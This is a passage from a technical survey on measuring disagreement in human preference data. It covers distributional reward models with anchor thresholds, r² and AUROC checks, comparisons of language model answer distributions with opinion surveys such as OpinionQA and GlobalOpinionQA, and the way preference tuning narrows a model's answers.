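Half of the annotators rate the divisive answer 1 and half rate it 5. Its mean of 3 and deviation of 2 gave it a 31% chance of beating an answer fixed at 4. Multiplying all three numbers by 10, to 30, 20 and 40, gives the same chance, so a predicted deviation of 2 has no meaning by itself. The ratio between two answers' deviations does stay the same when the scale changes.

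Even this relative information is reliable only within a prompt. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the predictions would fit the comparisons equally well with a different shift and multiplier for each prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this for a version of the Bradley–Terry model whose noise varies by prompt. A reward model will still predict that opinions differ more about an answer on abortion than about a recipe, or the reverse, because it uses the same parameters for both, but the comparisons don't determine which prediction is right.

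### Two anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the unit by adding judgments of single answers. The method sets a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂ and uses the share of people who would place an answer above each of them. If utilities follow a bell curve, these shares are

$$q_1 = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - t_1}{\sigma}\right), \qquad q_2 = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - t_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

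Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that have shares q₁ and q₂ below them. Then μ − t₁ = σz₁ and μ − t₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ and leaves t₂ − t₁ = σ(z₁ − z₂), so

$$\sigma = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above −1 and 16% place it above 1, then z₁ is about 0.99 and z₂ is about −0.99. The standard deviation is 2/1.99, or about 1, and the mean is 0. If the shares are 69% and 31%, z₁ and z₂ are about 0.50 and −0.50, so the standard deviation is about 2 and the mean is still 0. If the shares are 84% and 50%, the standard deviation is about 2 and the mean is about 1.

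These estimates can vary widely when the sample is small. If eight of ten people place an answer above the low threshold and two place it above the high one, the estimated standard deviation is 1.2. If seven place it above the low threshold and three above the high one, the estimate is 1.9. A trained model can reduce this error by learning from many similar answers.

The assumption that ratings follow a bell curve is a more serious weakness. On a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds at 2.5 and 3.5, half of the annotators place the divisive answer above both thresholds, so z₁ and z₂ are both zero and the formula divides by zero. If 49% of people rate an answer 1, 2% rate it 3 and 49% rate it 5, the shares above the two thresholds are 51% and 49%, and the formula gives a deviation of about 20. The true deviation is just under 2. A bell curve with a deviation of 20 would put 45% of ratings above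 5.5, although the scale ends at 5.

### What the anchored models achieved

The researchers first tested the method on simulated data with bell-shaped utilities. The anchored model recovered the means and deviations better than a model trained on comparisons alone, and it still did better when they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

The tests on real preference data are less informative about human disagreement because the anchors came from a model's scores rather than from a group of people. Either an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored every answer, and the researchers used the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores to sort the answers into low, middle and high. Each answer got its label from a single judge, so the anchors can't show how widely human opinions of it vary. The researchers also dropped every pair with an evenly split vote, which removed some of the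 most contested pairs from training.

The table shows the share of RewardBench pairs on which each model scored the better answer higher. The models are built on Llama language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. HelpSteer3 is a successor to HelpSteer2. PersonalLLM uses ten reward models in place of human annotators. The ranges cover the results for the three sources of anchors.

| Size and training data | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance | With two anchors |
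|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| 1 billion, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| 1 billion, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| 1 billion, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| 8 billion, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| 8 billion, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

The gains are large on MultiPref and small or uncertain elsewhere. On a second benchmark, PPE, the anchored models in the table scored between 1.1 points lower and 2.2 points higher than the corresponding mean-and-variance models.

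It is also unclear whether the gains come from better variances. The reward model that supplied one set of anchor labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench itself, so the anchored models may have improved by learning which answers it scores highly. The baselines didn't receive these labels, so a Bradley–Terry model trained with them would make a fairer comparison.

The researchers also found that, without anchors, predicted means and deviations were strongly correlated on HelpSteer2, and that anchors weakened the correlation. They interpret this as a separation of quality from uncertainty. However, the ambiguity they proved can't cause the correlation, because adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and deviations by the same number, doesn't change it. The cause might be the network, which computes both numbers from the same internal summary of the answer, or a different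 multiplier for each prompt. People might also really disagree more about some kinds of good answers. The weaker correlation therefore isn't evidence that the new deviations are correct.

### The share of variation that answers explain

A developer who has only comparisons can use a measure that doesn't depend on the unit. This is the r² of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the share of all variation in scores that the answers themselves account for. Multiplying every mean and deviation by c multiplies each variance by c², which cancels:

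$$\frac{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]} = r^2$$

Adding a constant to all the means changes neither term. A low r² suggests that something missing from the model's input has a large effect on the judgments. In the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, the categorical model's values were lower throughout, but both kinds of model gave their lowest value on the mixed data:

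| Training judgments | r², mean and variance | r², categories |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The measure detected the conflict between the two criteria, but a developer can't use a fixed cutoff, because a value of 0.53 came from mixed criteria with one kind of model and from a single criterion with the other. Part of the difference may arise because the categorical model's training includes a bonus for spread-out predictions, which lowers its r².

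The researchers also made the conflict easier to detect. Most prompts in the original harmlessness set tried to provoke harmful behavior, so a model could guess the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Natural disagreements might lower r² much less. The measure also doesn't separate disagreement from carelessness, since both count as hidden context.

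Finally, r² stays the same if every prompt's means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same number, but it can change if the multiplier differs between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two answers, with means of −1 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 for both answers to the first prompt and 2 for both answers to the second. Across all four answers, r² is 1/(1 + 2.125), or 0.32. Multiplying the first prompt's means and standard deviations by 4 raises r² to 0.68, although every predicted preference stays the same. Calculating r² separately for each prompt avoids this, giving 0.8 and 0.2, with an average of 0.5, both before and after the change.

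### Detecting contested pairs

With several judgments per pair, a developer can check whether the model predicts disagreement on the pairs where people actually disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on 500 pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The models had to identify pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. These pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

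Each method gave every pair a disagreement score. For a single-score model, the disagreement score rose as the two answers' scores got closer. For a mean-and-variance model, it rose with the sum of the two deviations and fell as the gap between the means grew. The researchers tuned the balance between these two terms on 500 other pairs. For the five-category classifier, it was the probability of a 1 multiplied by the probability of a 5.

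The researchers measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn contested pair has a higher disagreement score than a randomly drawn uncontested pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | – |
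| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated ratings | – | 0.488 |
| Regression, all ratings | – | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five rating categories | – | 0.648 |

Every distributional model did better than every single-score model on the same data. A small gap between two answers' scores is a poor sign of disagreement because everyone may find the answers equally good. Single-score models can also predict large gaps where people are divided. On HelpSteer2, the regression model trained on aggregated ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. For the most sharply divided pairs, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap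 for ties.

Even so, 0.648 is modest. If the disagreement scores of contested and other HelpSteer2 pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs would catch about 23% of the contested ones. Only about 29% of the flagged pairs would be contested, compared with 15% of all pairs. That could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too unreliable for deciding automatically that an answer is controversial.

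The test sets are also small. If contested pairs were as common in them as in the full datasets, one had about 55 contested pairs and the other about 75, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The 0.549 for the 2023 loss could easily be due to chance, and the lead of the five categories over the bell curves on HelpSteer2 is uncertain.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the single-score models. An AUROC of 0.400 means that Nemotron's scores were usually further apart on contested pairs than on other pairs. Treating a large gap as the sign of disagreement would have given an AUROC of 0.600, almost as good as the best distributional model on MultiPref. Nemotron is much larger than the distributional models, however. A developer would also need some contested pairs to find out whether a large or a small gap signals disagreement, but the distributional models used such pairs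 for tuning too.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the five-category classifier to answers from WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts whose answers it predicted would be most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the prompt was unclear. These are plausible reasons for people to disagree, but the counts would be more convincing if compared with those for 50 randomly chosen prompts.

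### Comparing whole distributions with people's ratings

AUROC depends only on the order of the disagreement scores, so a model could do well on it and still predict the wrong shares. Wang and colleagues tested the shares directly by comparing samples from their diffusion model with the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, that several annotators had given to answers in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the answers, and 24% had both low and high ratings.

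The most informative baseline is a global prior, which predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every answer. A model has to learn something about individual answers to beat it. The researchers compared the predicted and actual distributions using three measures, for which lower is better. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, and doesn't depend on the order of the ratings. The third measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of ratings in each category. Half of that sum is the share of predicted ratings in the wrong category.

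| Measure | Helpfulness, diffusion | Helpfulness, prior | Correctness, diffusion | Correctness, prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model was better than the prior on all three measures. For correctness, it had the lower Wasserstein distance, but the prior was better on the other two. Apparently, the model's correctness ratings were closer to people's on the scale but not more often in the right category. Even for helpfulness, about 45% of the model's predicted ratings were in the wrong category, compared with 51% for the prior.

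Some of this error arises because HelpSteer2 has only three to five raters per answer. If half of all people rate an answer 0 and half rate it 4, a model that predicts this split exactly will still have an average Wasserstein distance of 0.75 from four people's ratings, since four ratings often split 3–1 or 4–0. Most answers are less divisive, so a perfect model would average less than 0.75. Without knowing how much less, we can't tell how close 0.804 is to the best possible result. The other baselines in this test were a single bell curve for all answers and a point prediction. A categorical or quantile model might do as well as the diffusion model.

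Wang and colleagues also counted how often the samples fell into separate groups on the scale, which they treated as a prediction of several peaks. For helpfulness, the model predicted several peaks for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings were at most one point apart. The figure was 55.5% for answers with a wider range and 63.2% for those with both low and high ratings. The results for correctness were almost the same.

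The number of predicted peaks therefore rises with human disagreement, but false alarms are frequent. Since 43% of the answers had a wide range of ratings, these rates imply that about 47% of the predictions of several peaks were for answers on which the annotators roughly agreed. Some of these predictions may be right, since a handful of annotators can agree by chance about an answer that divides the public. The model also missed 36.8% of the answers with both low and high ratings. Chance can't explain these misses as easily, because the annotators had actually disagreed.

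### A checklist

A developer can run most of these checks with a few hundred answers or pairs, each judged by several people:

- Predict the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer, and compare this baseline with the model on several measures. If the baseline wins on any of them, find out which answers are responsible before relying on the predicted shares.
- Rank pairs by the score gap of an ordinary reward model, trying both directions, and by the difference in length between the answers. If either finds contested pairs as well as the predicted variance does, a distributional model isn't needed for that purpose.
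- Divide each answer's raters into two random halves and measure the distance between them. If the halves are far apart, much of the model's measured error may be due to having so few raters.
- Train the model again from a different random starting point. If the predicted votes stay the same but the deviations change, the data do not determine the deviations.
- Take the pairs for which the model predicts that 70–80% of people prefer one answer, and count the actual votes. About 75% should be for that answer. One vote per pair is enough if there are many pairs, but a model can pass this test and still be wrong about the spread of ratings for single answers.
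- Look at answers that all the raters scored alike. Frequent predictions of several peaks are a warning sign, as are bell curves that extend far beyond the ends of the rating scale.
- Ask some annotators the same questions again after a few days. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the model has mostly learned inconsistency.
- Before comparing predicted deviations across prompts, check that the training data included ratings or human anchors with the same meaning for every prompt.

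## Comparing a language model's answers with surveys

A policy model's answers can also match or miss the spread of opinion. Surveys are the usual standard for checking this, because polling organizations have already put thousands of multiple-choice questions to large samples of people. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose survey questions on the topics of interest.
2. Build the human distribution. Add up the respondents' answers, counting each person by their survey weight, to get the share of the population or group that chose each option.
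3. Obtain the model's distribution over the same options.
4. Compute a distance between the two distributions for each question, and average it over the questions.
5. Compare the average with baselines, such as a guess that gives every option an equal share, or the distance between two groups of people.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover topics from gun ownership to trust in science, and each poll had about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. The researchers used Pew's weights to build distributions of answers for the whole population and for 60 demographic groups.

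The nine models tested are all now outdated. All 60 groups were closer to the general population than any of the models was. Most models were about as far from the population as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. All of the models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped a little, but the gaps between groups remained. The smallest model, ada, came closer to conservatives, moderates and liberals alike than davinci, a model from the same family with 500 times as many parameters. This suggests that the score may not measure how much a model has learned about public opinion.

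GlobalOpinionQA extends the idea to other countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, 2,556 in all. Their formula counts each respondent in a country equally instead of using weights. They ran three experiments on one of Anthropic's chat models:

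- With the questions as written, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.
- When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers became most similar to that country's.
- When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak the language. In Russian, for example, they stayed closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

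These results describe a single model from 2023, but the dataset and the method are still in use.

### Measuring the distance

One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues measure similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

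$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If we assume for simplicity that everyone chose one of the two options, the American and model shares for "a strong economy" average 21.3%. The two KL divergences from this average are 0.145 and 0.267. Their mean is 0.206, and its square root gives a distance of 0.45, so the similarity is about 0.55. The same steps for Russia give a distance of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.22.

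Like the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores any order among the options. Santurkar and colleagues imagine that everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends with "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount", the next option, and another always answers "not at all". The distance is 1 for both models, although the first model's answer is much closer to the public's.

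They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far probability must move along the scale. For N ordered options numbered from 1, it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

$$W(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \big| P(k) - Q(k) \big|$$

Here P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of answers at option k or below. The first model's distance is 1 and the second's is 3. The alignment score is 1 minus the distance divided by its largest possible value, N − 1, so the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) applies the same score to opinion in many countries.

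The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. In the Pew question on education spending, the four options, from "a top priority" down to "should not be done", got 53.8%, 34.0%, 8.2% and 3.9% of the answers. Three imaginary models would get these results:

| Model's answers | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "a top priority" | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
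| Each option equally often | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Always "should not be done" | 0.94 | 2.38 | 0.21 |

The model that spreads its answers evenly has the smallest Jensen–Shannon distance from the public, but the model that always gives the most popular answer has a smaller Wasserstein distance, even though it leaves out nearly half the population. A model can therefore get a good alignment score without reproducing the spread of opinion.

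The Wasserstein distance also treats every pair of neighboring options as equally far apart. Options that don't fit on the scale need special rules. Santurkar and colleagues place a final option such as "neither" in the middle of the scale and compare refusals to answer separately. The Wasserstein distance has no clear meaning for questions whose options have no natural order, such as a choice between several causes of a problem.

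Other measures can give still different results. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models' answers to a survey of security experts looked close to the experts' answers by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but for most models the fit was much worse by a chi-square measure. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports three measures side by side, which at least lets readers see where the results differ.

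### Three ways to read a model's distribution

The third step is harder than it looks. Researchers have two ways to measure a model's answer distribution, which is the proportion of the time it gives each answer.

The first method uses token probabilities. The researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as its next token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher then rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%. This takes one run of the model per question, but it requires access to the probabilities and forces the model to answer with a letter.

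The second is repeated sampling, where the researcher asks the question in many separate conversations and counts the answers. If the model may reply only with a letter and the developer's sampling settings leave its probabilities unchanged, the proportions of answers converge to the token probabilities. Repeated sampling also works when the model reasons first or answers in its own words. With 1,000 samples, the standard error for an even split is 1.6 percentage points. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) explains that more samples reduce this noise but not any gap between the model's long-run proportions and the target.

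A researcher can instead ask the model to write down what percentage of a population would choose each option. These percentages are the model's stated distribution, a forecast of other people's answers.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, show how much the results of these methods can differ. They told models the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the stated odds. The models did much better when asked to write a sequence of 30 flips or to state the percentages.

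The researchers then used 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. They asked each model to answer as a group, such as Democrats or women. The table shows the average total variation distance, which is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the group's answers.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
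|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving each option an equal share has an error of 0.363. Every model's written percentages had a lower error than this. Token probabilities had a higher error for every model tested on them, because they are concentrated on one or two options. Flattening them with temperature scaling reduced GPT-4's error to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469.

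The sequences are at a disadvantage, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115. If this noise adds to a model's own error as independent errors do, it would raise GPT-4's error from 0.229 to about 0.26. That could explain around half of the gap between GPT-4's stated percentages and its sequences, but a much smaller part of the gap for Claude Opus.

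Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the groups' answers to the questions about books and American opinion. People's guesses had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers find this discouraging, since nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about each other. Showing a model the real results for five similar questions improved its predictions.

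More recent models make better forecasts. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 Pew questions about the economy. The percentages stated by Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, had an average error of 0.142, compared with 0.271 for giving every option an equal share. To test repeated sampling, the researchers had smaller models answer in their own words without seeing the options, and an AI judge assigned each reply to an option. Three models trained as chat assistants had errors of 0.37 to 0.46, worse than equal shares, although two of the three beat equal shares with their stated percentages. Base models did much better at giving varied answers. The judge agreed only moderately with a human expert, so misclassified replies may account for some of the error.

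### When forecasts and answers disagree

Meister and colleagues conclude that token probabilities underestimate what models can do. This is right if the aim is to forecast a survey. But an accurate forecast doesn't show which opinions a chatbot's users will encounter, because users who ask for an answer don't see the forecast.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured the conflict between models' token probabilities and their stated percentages on the World Values Survey. They asked three models to answer as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and also to state the percentage of people there who would choose each answer. The most likely answer differed between the two methods for 37% of questions. The stated percentages had alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the token probabilities. Both methods were about equally good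 at identifying the most popular human answer, so the higher scores came from matching the shape of the distribution more closely.

The researchers describe that shape by its normalized entropy, which is 0 if all answers fall on one option and 1 if they are spread evenly. The entropy of human answers averaged 0.77. The token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51, and the stated percentages were somewhat too even, at 0.83 to 0.87.

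Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two:

$$D = w\, D_{\text{token}} + (1 - w)\, D_{\text{stated}}$$

They choose the weight w so that the mixture usually has the same top answer as the token probabilities but otherwise stays close to the stated percentages. Suppose the token probabilities for four options are 90%, 10%, 0% and 0%, and the stated percentages are 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Any weight above one-ninth on the token probabilities puts the first option on top. At one-ninth, the mixture is about 37%, 37%, 18% and 9%, which is still close to the stated percentages.

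Across six models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, the stated percentages had the same top answer as the token probabilities in 71.6% of cases, and the mixture did in 95.6%. The average error against human opinion was 0.288 for the stated percentages and 0.338 for the mixture. Giving every answer an equal share had an error of 0.363 in the tests by Meister and colleagues, so the mixture loses most of the advantage over that method, although Liu and colleagues call the increase in error slight. The higher agreement is largely a result of the training, which rewards it.

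The mixture describes neither the answers that a model gives nor its best forecast. To pilot a survey, a developer would do better to use the stated percentages and draw simulated answers from them with a random number generator, as Meister and colleagues suggest. Developers should sample a chatbot's answers if they want to know how it responds to people. Still, Liu and colleagues sensibly advise reporting how often the stated percentages and sampled answers agree, since readers can infer little about one from a high score for the other.

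### What a blind guess would score

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out. The democracy question shows why. The last column of this table gives the similarity between each country's answers and an even split:

| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model | Similarity to an even split |
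|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

A coin flip matches the survey answers more closely than the model does in all three countries. The coin flip also appears to represent Turks and Americans better than Russians, though it contains no information about any of them. A model that spreads its answers evenly will always look closest to the most divided populations.

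*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) argues that this explains many published results. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and read the answers from the token probabilities. They found that base models, averaged over different orders of the options, gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Chat models' answers varied more, but even GPT-4, which matched the census best, was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

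These questions concern facts about the respondent, such as sex, income and whether she has given birth in the past year. A language model has no true answer to them, so giving each option equal probability is a reasonable response. But the researchers found the same pattern with the opinion questions used in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. In the Pew data, these groups also have the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories, such as income or religion.

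Evenness can't explain the closeness to American opinion in the democracy example, because that model put nearly all its probability on one option. But evenness can also inflate similarity when a model states percentages. In *Speak vs. Know*, Mongolia ranked second of the 66 countries and regions in similarity to the stated percentages of OLMo, an open model that had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly, and Mongolia fell to tenth when the comparison used the mixture, which is less even.

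Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build the baseline into the score. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and economic games as well as surveys, and rescales the total variation distance (TV):

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(\text{human}, \text{model})}{\mathrm{TV}(\text{human}, \text{equal shares})}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100, and predicting equal shares for every answer scores 0. The score can become extreme when people are almost evenly divided, because the denominator is then close to zero. For Americans on the democracy question, the model's error is 39.9 percentage points and the error from predicting equal shares is 8.8, so the score is −353. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using the average denominator for each dataset. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

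The same rescaling allows a rough comparison with other results. In Meister and colleagues' study, GPT-4's stated percentages would score 37 and its token probabilities would score −52. Claude Opus 4.6 would score 48 on the 59 economic questions. Newer models have therefore improved on a blind guess, but Claude Opus 4.6's forecasts still had about half the guess's error.

### Small samples and divided countries

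Surveys also have errors, especially for small groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with groups of respondents to the World Values Survey, including one of 15 people and one of 350. If opinion is evenly split between two answers, the standard error is 13 percentage points for 15 people and under 3 for 350. A model that predicted the split exactly would appear to be wrong by an average of 10 points for the small group and 2 for the large one. Sampling error makes models appear to represent small groups less accurately than they do.

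To allow for this, the study resamples the respondents many times and recomputes the distance each time, which gives a range of plausible values. It then ranks a model's worst cases by the low end of that range, so that a group counts as badly represented only when the data clearly support it. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) provides another reference point by reporting, with a 95% interval, how far two samples of people differ from each other. A model that predicted the population's true distribution would be somewhat closer to a sample than a second sample of the same size would be, because the second sample has its own sampling error.

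National figures can also hide divisions within a country. Suppose 90% of city dwellers and 10% of rural people support a policy, and the two groups are equally large. A model that predicts a 50–50 split for each group matches the national figure but is off by 40 percentage points for both groups. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a country leaves out much of this variation.

An average over many questions can hide errors too. Asking how a Russian would respond made the model's answers more similar to Russian opinion overall. But when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. About 31% of Russians surveyed chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "morally acceptable". The model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity,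 which is closer to a stereotype than to the survey results.

Separate results for each group would reveal some of these errors. Half of SimBench's overall score comes from groups that share one characteristic, such as an age range. Hu and colleagues did not combine characteristics to study narrower groups, such as women aged 30 to 49, because the samples became too small to give reliable distributions.

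### The order and wording of questions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that all 43 models favored the option labeled "A", and small models did so especially strongly. GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on the order of the options in the question about sex. People tend to choose whichever option comes first, whereas the models favored the letter "A" even when it appeared elsewhere in the list.

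Both original benchmark studies checked for such effects. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and with the options in different orders, and Durmus and colleagues shuffled the options. The main conclusions held in both studies, which is good evidence that the results don't depend on one arbitrary order. These checks don't answer the objection about evenness, because a model whose answers are close to even will match the most divided groups in any order.

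The language of a question can also change the answer. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether the government should be able to prevent public calls for violent protest. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, the model said the government should, as did 57% of Turkish respondents. When asked the question itself in Turkish, it defended people's right to make such statements. The prompts differed in task as well as language, since the first was a request to predict a Turkish person's response and the second was a request for an answer.

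A careful comparison would average over several wordings and option orders, and report how much the results vary. Free-text answers avoid the problem of option order, as Grief-Albert and colleagues point out, but then someone has to sort them.

### Whether surveys suit language models at all

A survey result about people rests on the assumptions that each respondent has an opinion, or can at least form one, and that the sample represents a population. Neither assumption carries over to a single model that gives different answers with different probabilities. Durmus and colleagues accept that the surveys were not designed for language models and have limited validity as measures of them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues go further, warning that an established survey's quality doesn't automatically extend to token probabilities.

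The objection is weaker when a developer claims only to measure how often a model chooses each option and compare the figures with a population's, since this doesn't assume that the model holds opinions. Santurkar and colleagues say explicitly that they don't attribute opinions to models. They describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding groups that a model represents badly, and warn against optimizing the score indiscriminately, because matching a population exactly would mean reproducing its prejudices.

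Multiple-choice answers may not predict what a chatbot writes in an ordinary conversation, where users rarely give it a list of options. A chatbot might pick "a top priority" every time on the education question but give a balanced summary to someone who asks about school budgets. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to such conversations.

Meister and colleagues defend closed questions on practical grounds. Many models refuse to write at length about controversial topics, nobody knows exactly how users phrase such questions, and grading long answers is expensive and introduces the grader's own biases. Closed questions are cheap, repeatable and directly comparable with human data. These are good reasons to use them for comparing models or forecasting surveys, but they don't show that the results reflect what a chatbot says in conversation. Developers who care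 about that should also sample free-text answers to realistic questions.

Surveys can also be older than the text a model learned from. The economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used date from 2019, while their models learned from text written up to 2024 or 2025. A model that perfectly reflected opinion in 2025 would lose points wherever people had changed their minds since 2019, because the score would count these differences as mistakes.

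## Why preference tuning narrows a model's answers

When chat models answer survey questions, they tend to put most of their probability on one or two options, even where people are divided. The literature often calls this "mode collapse", but the milder term "narrowing" fits models that keep some variety. Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers even if annotators vote honestly and the reward model predicts their votes perfectly, because the policy that scores best in training gives more one-sided answers than the population does. Other parts of training can also narrow the answers.

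### The policy that training aims for

Preference tuning maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the instruction-tuned model. For a single prompt, this is a sum over all possible answers y:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

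The right side only moves the reward inside the logarithm. The products in its denominator don't generally add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z, to get a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z$$

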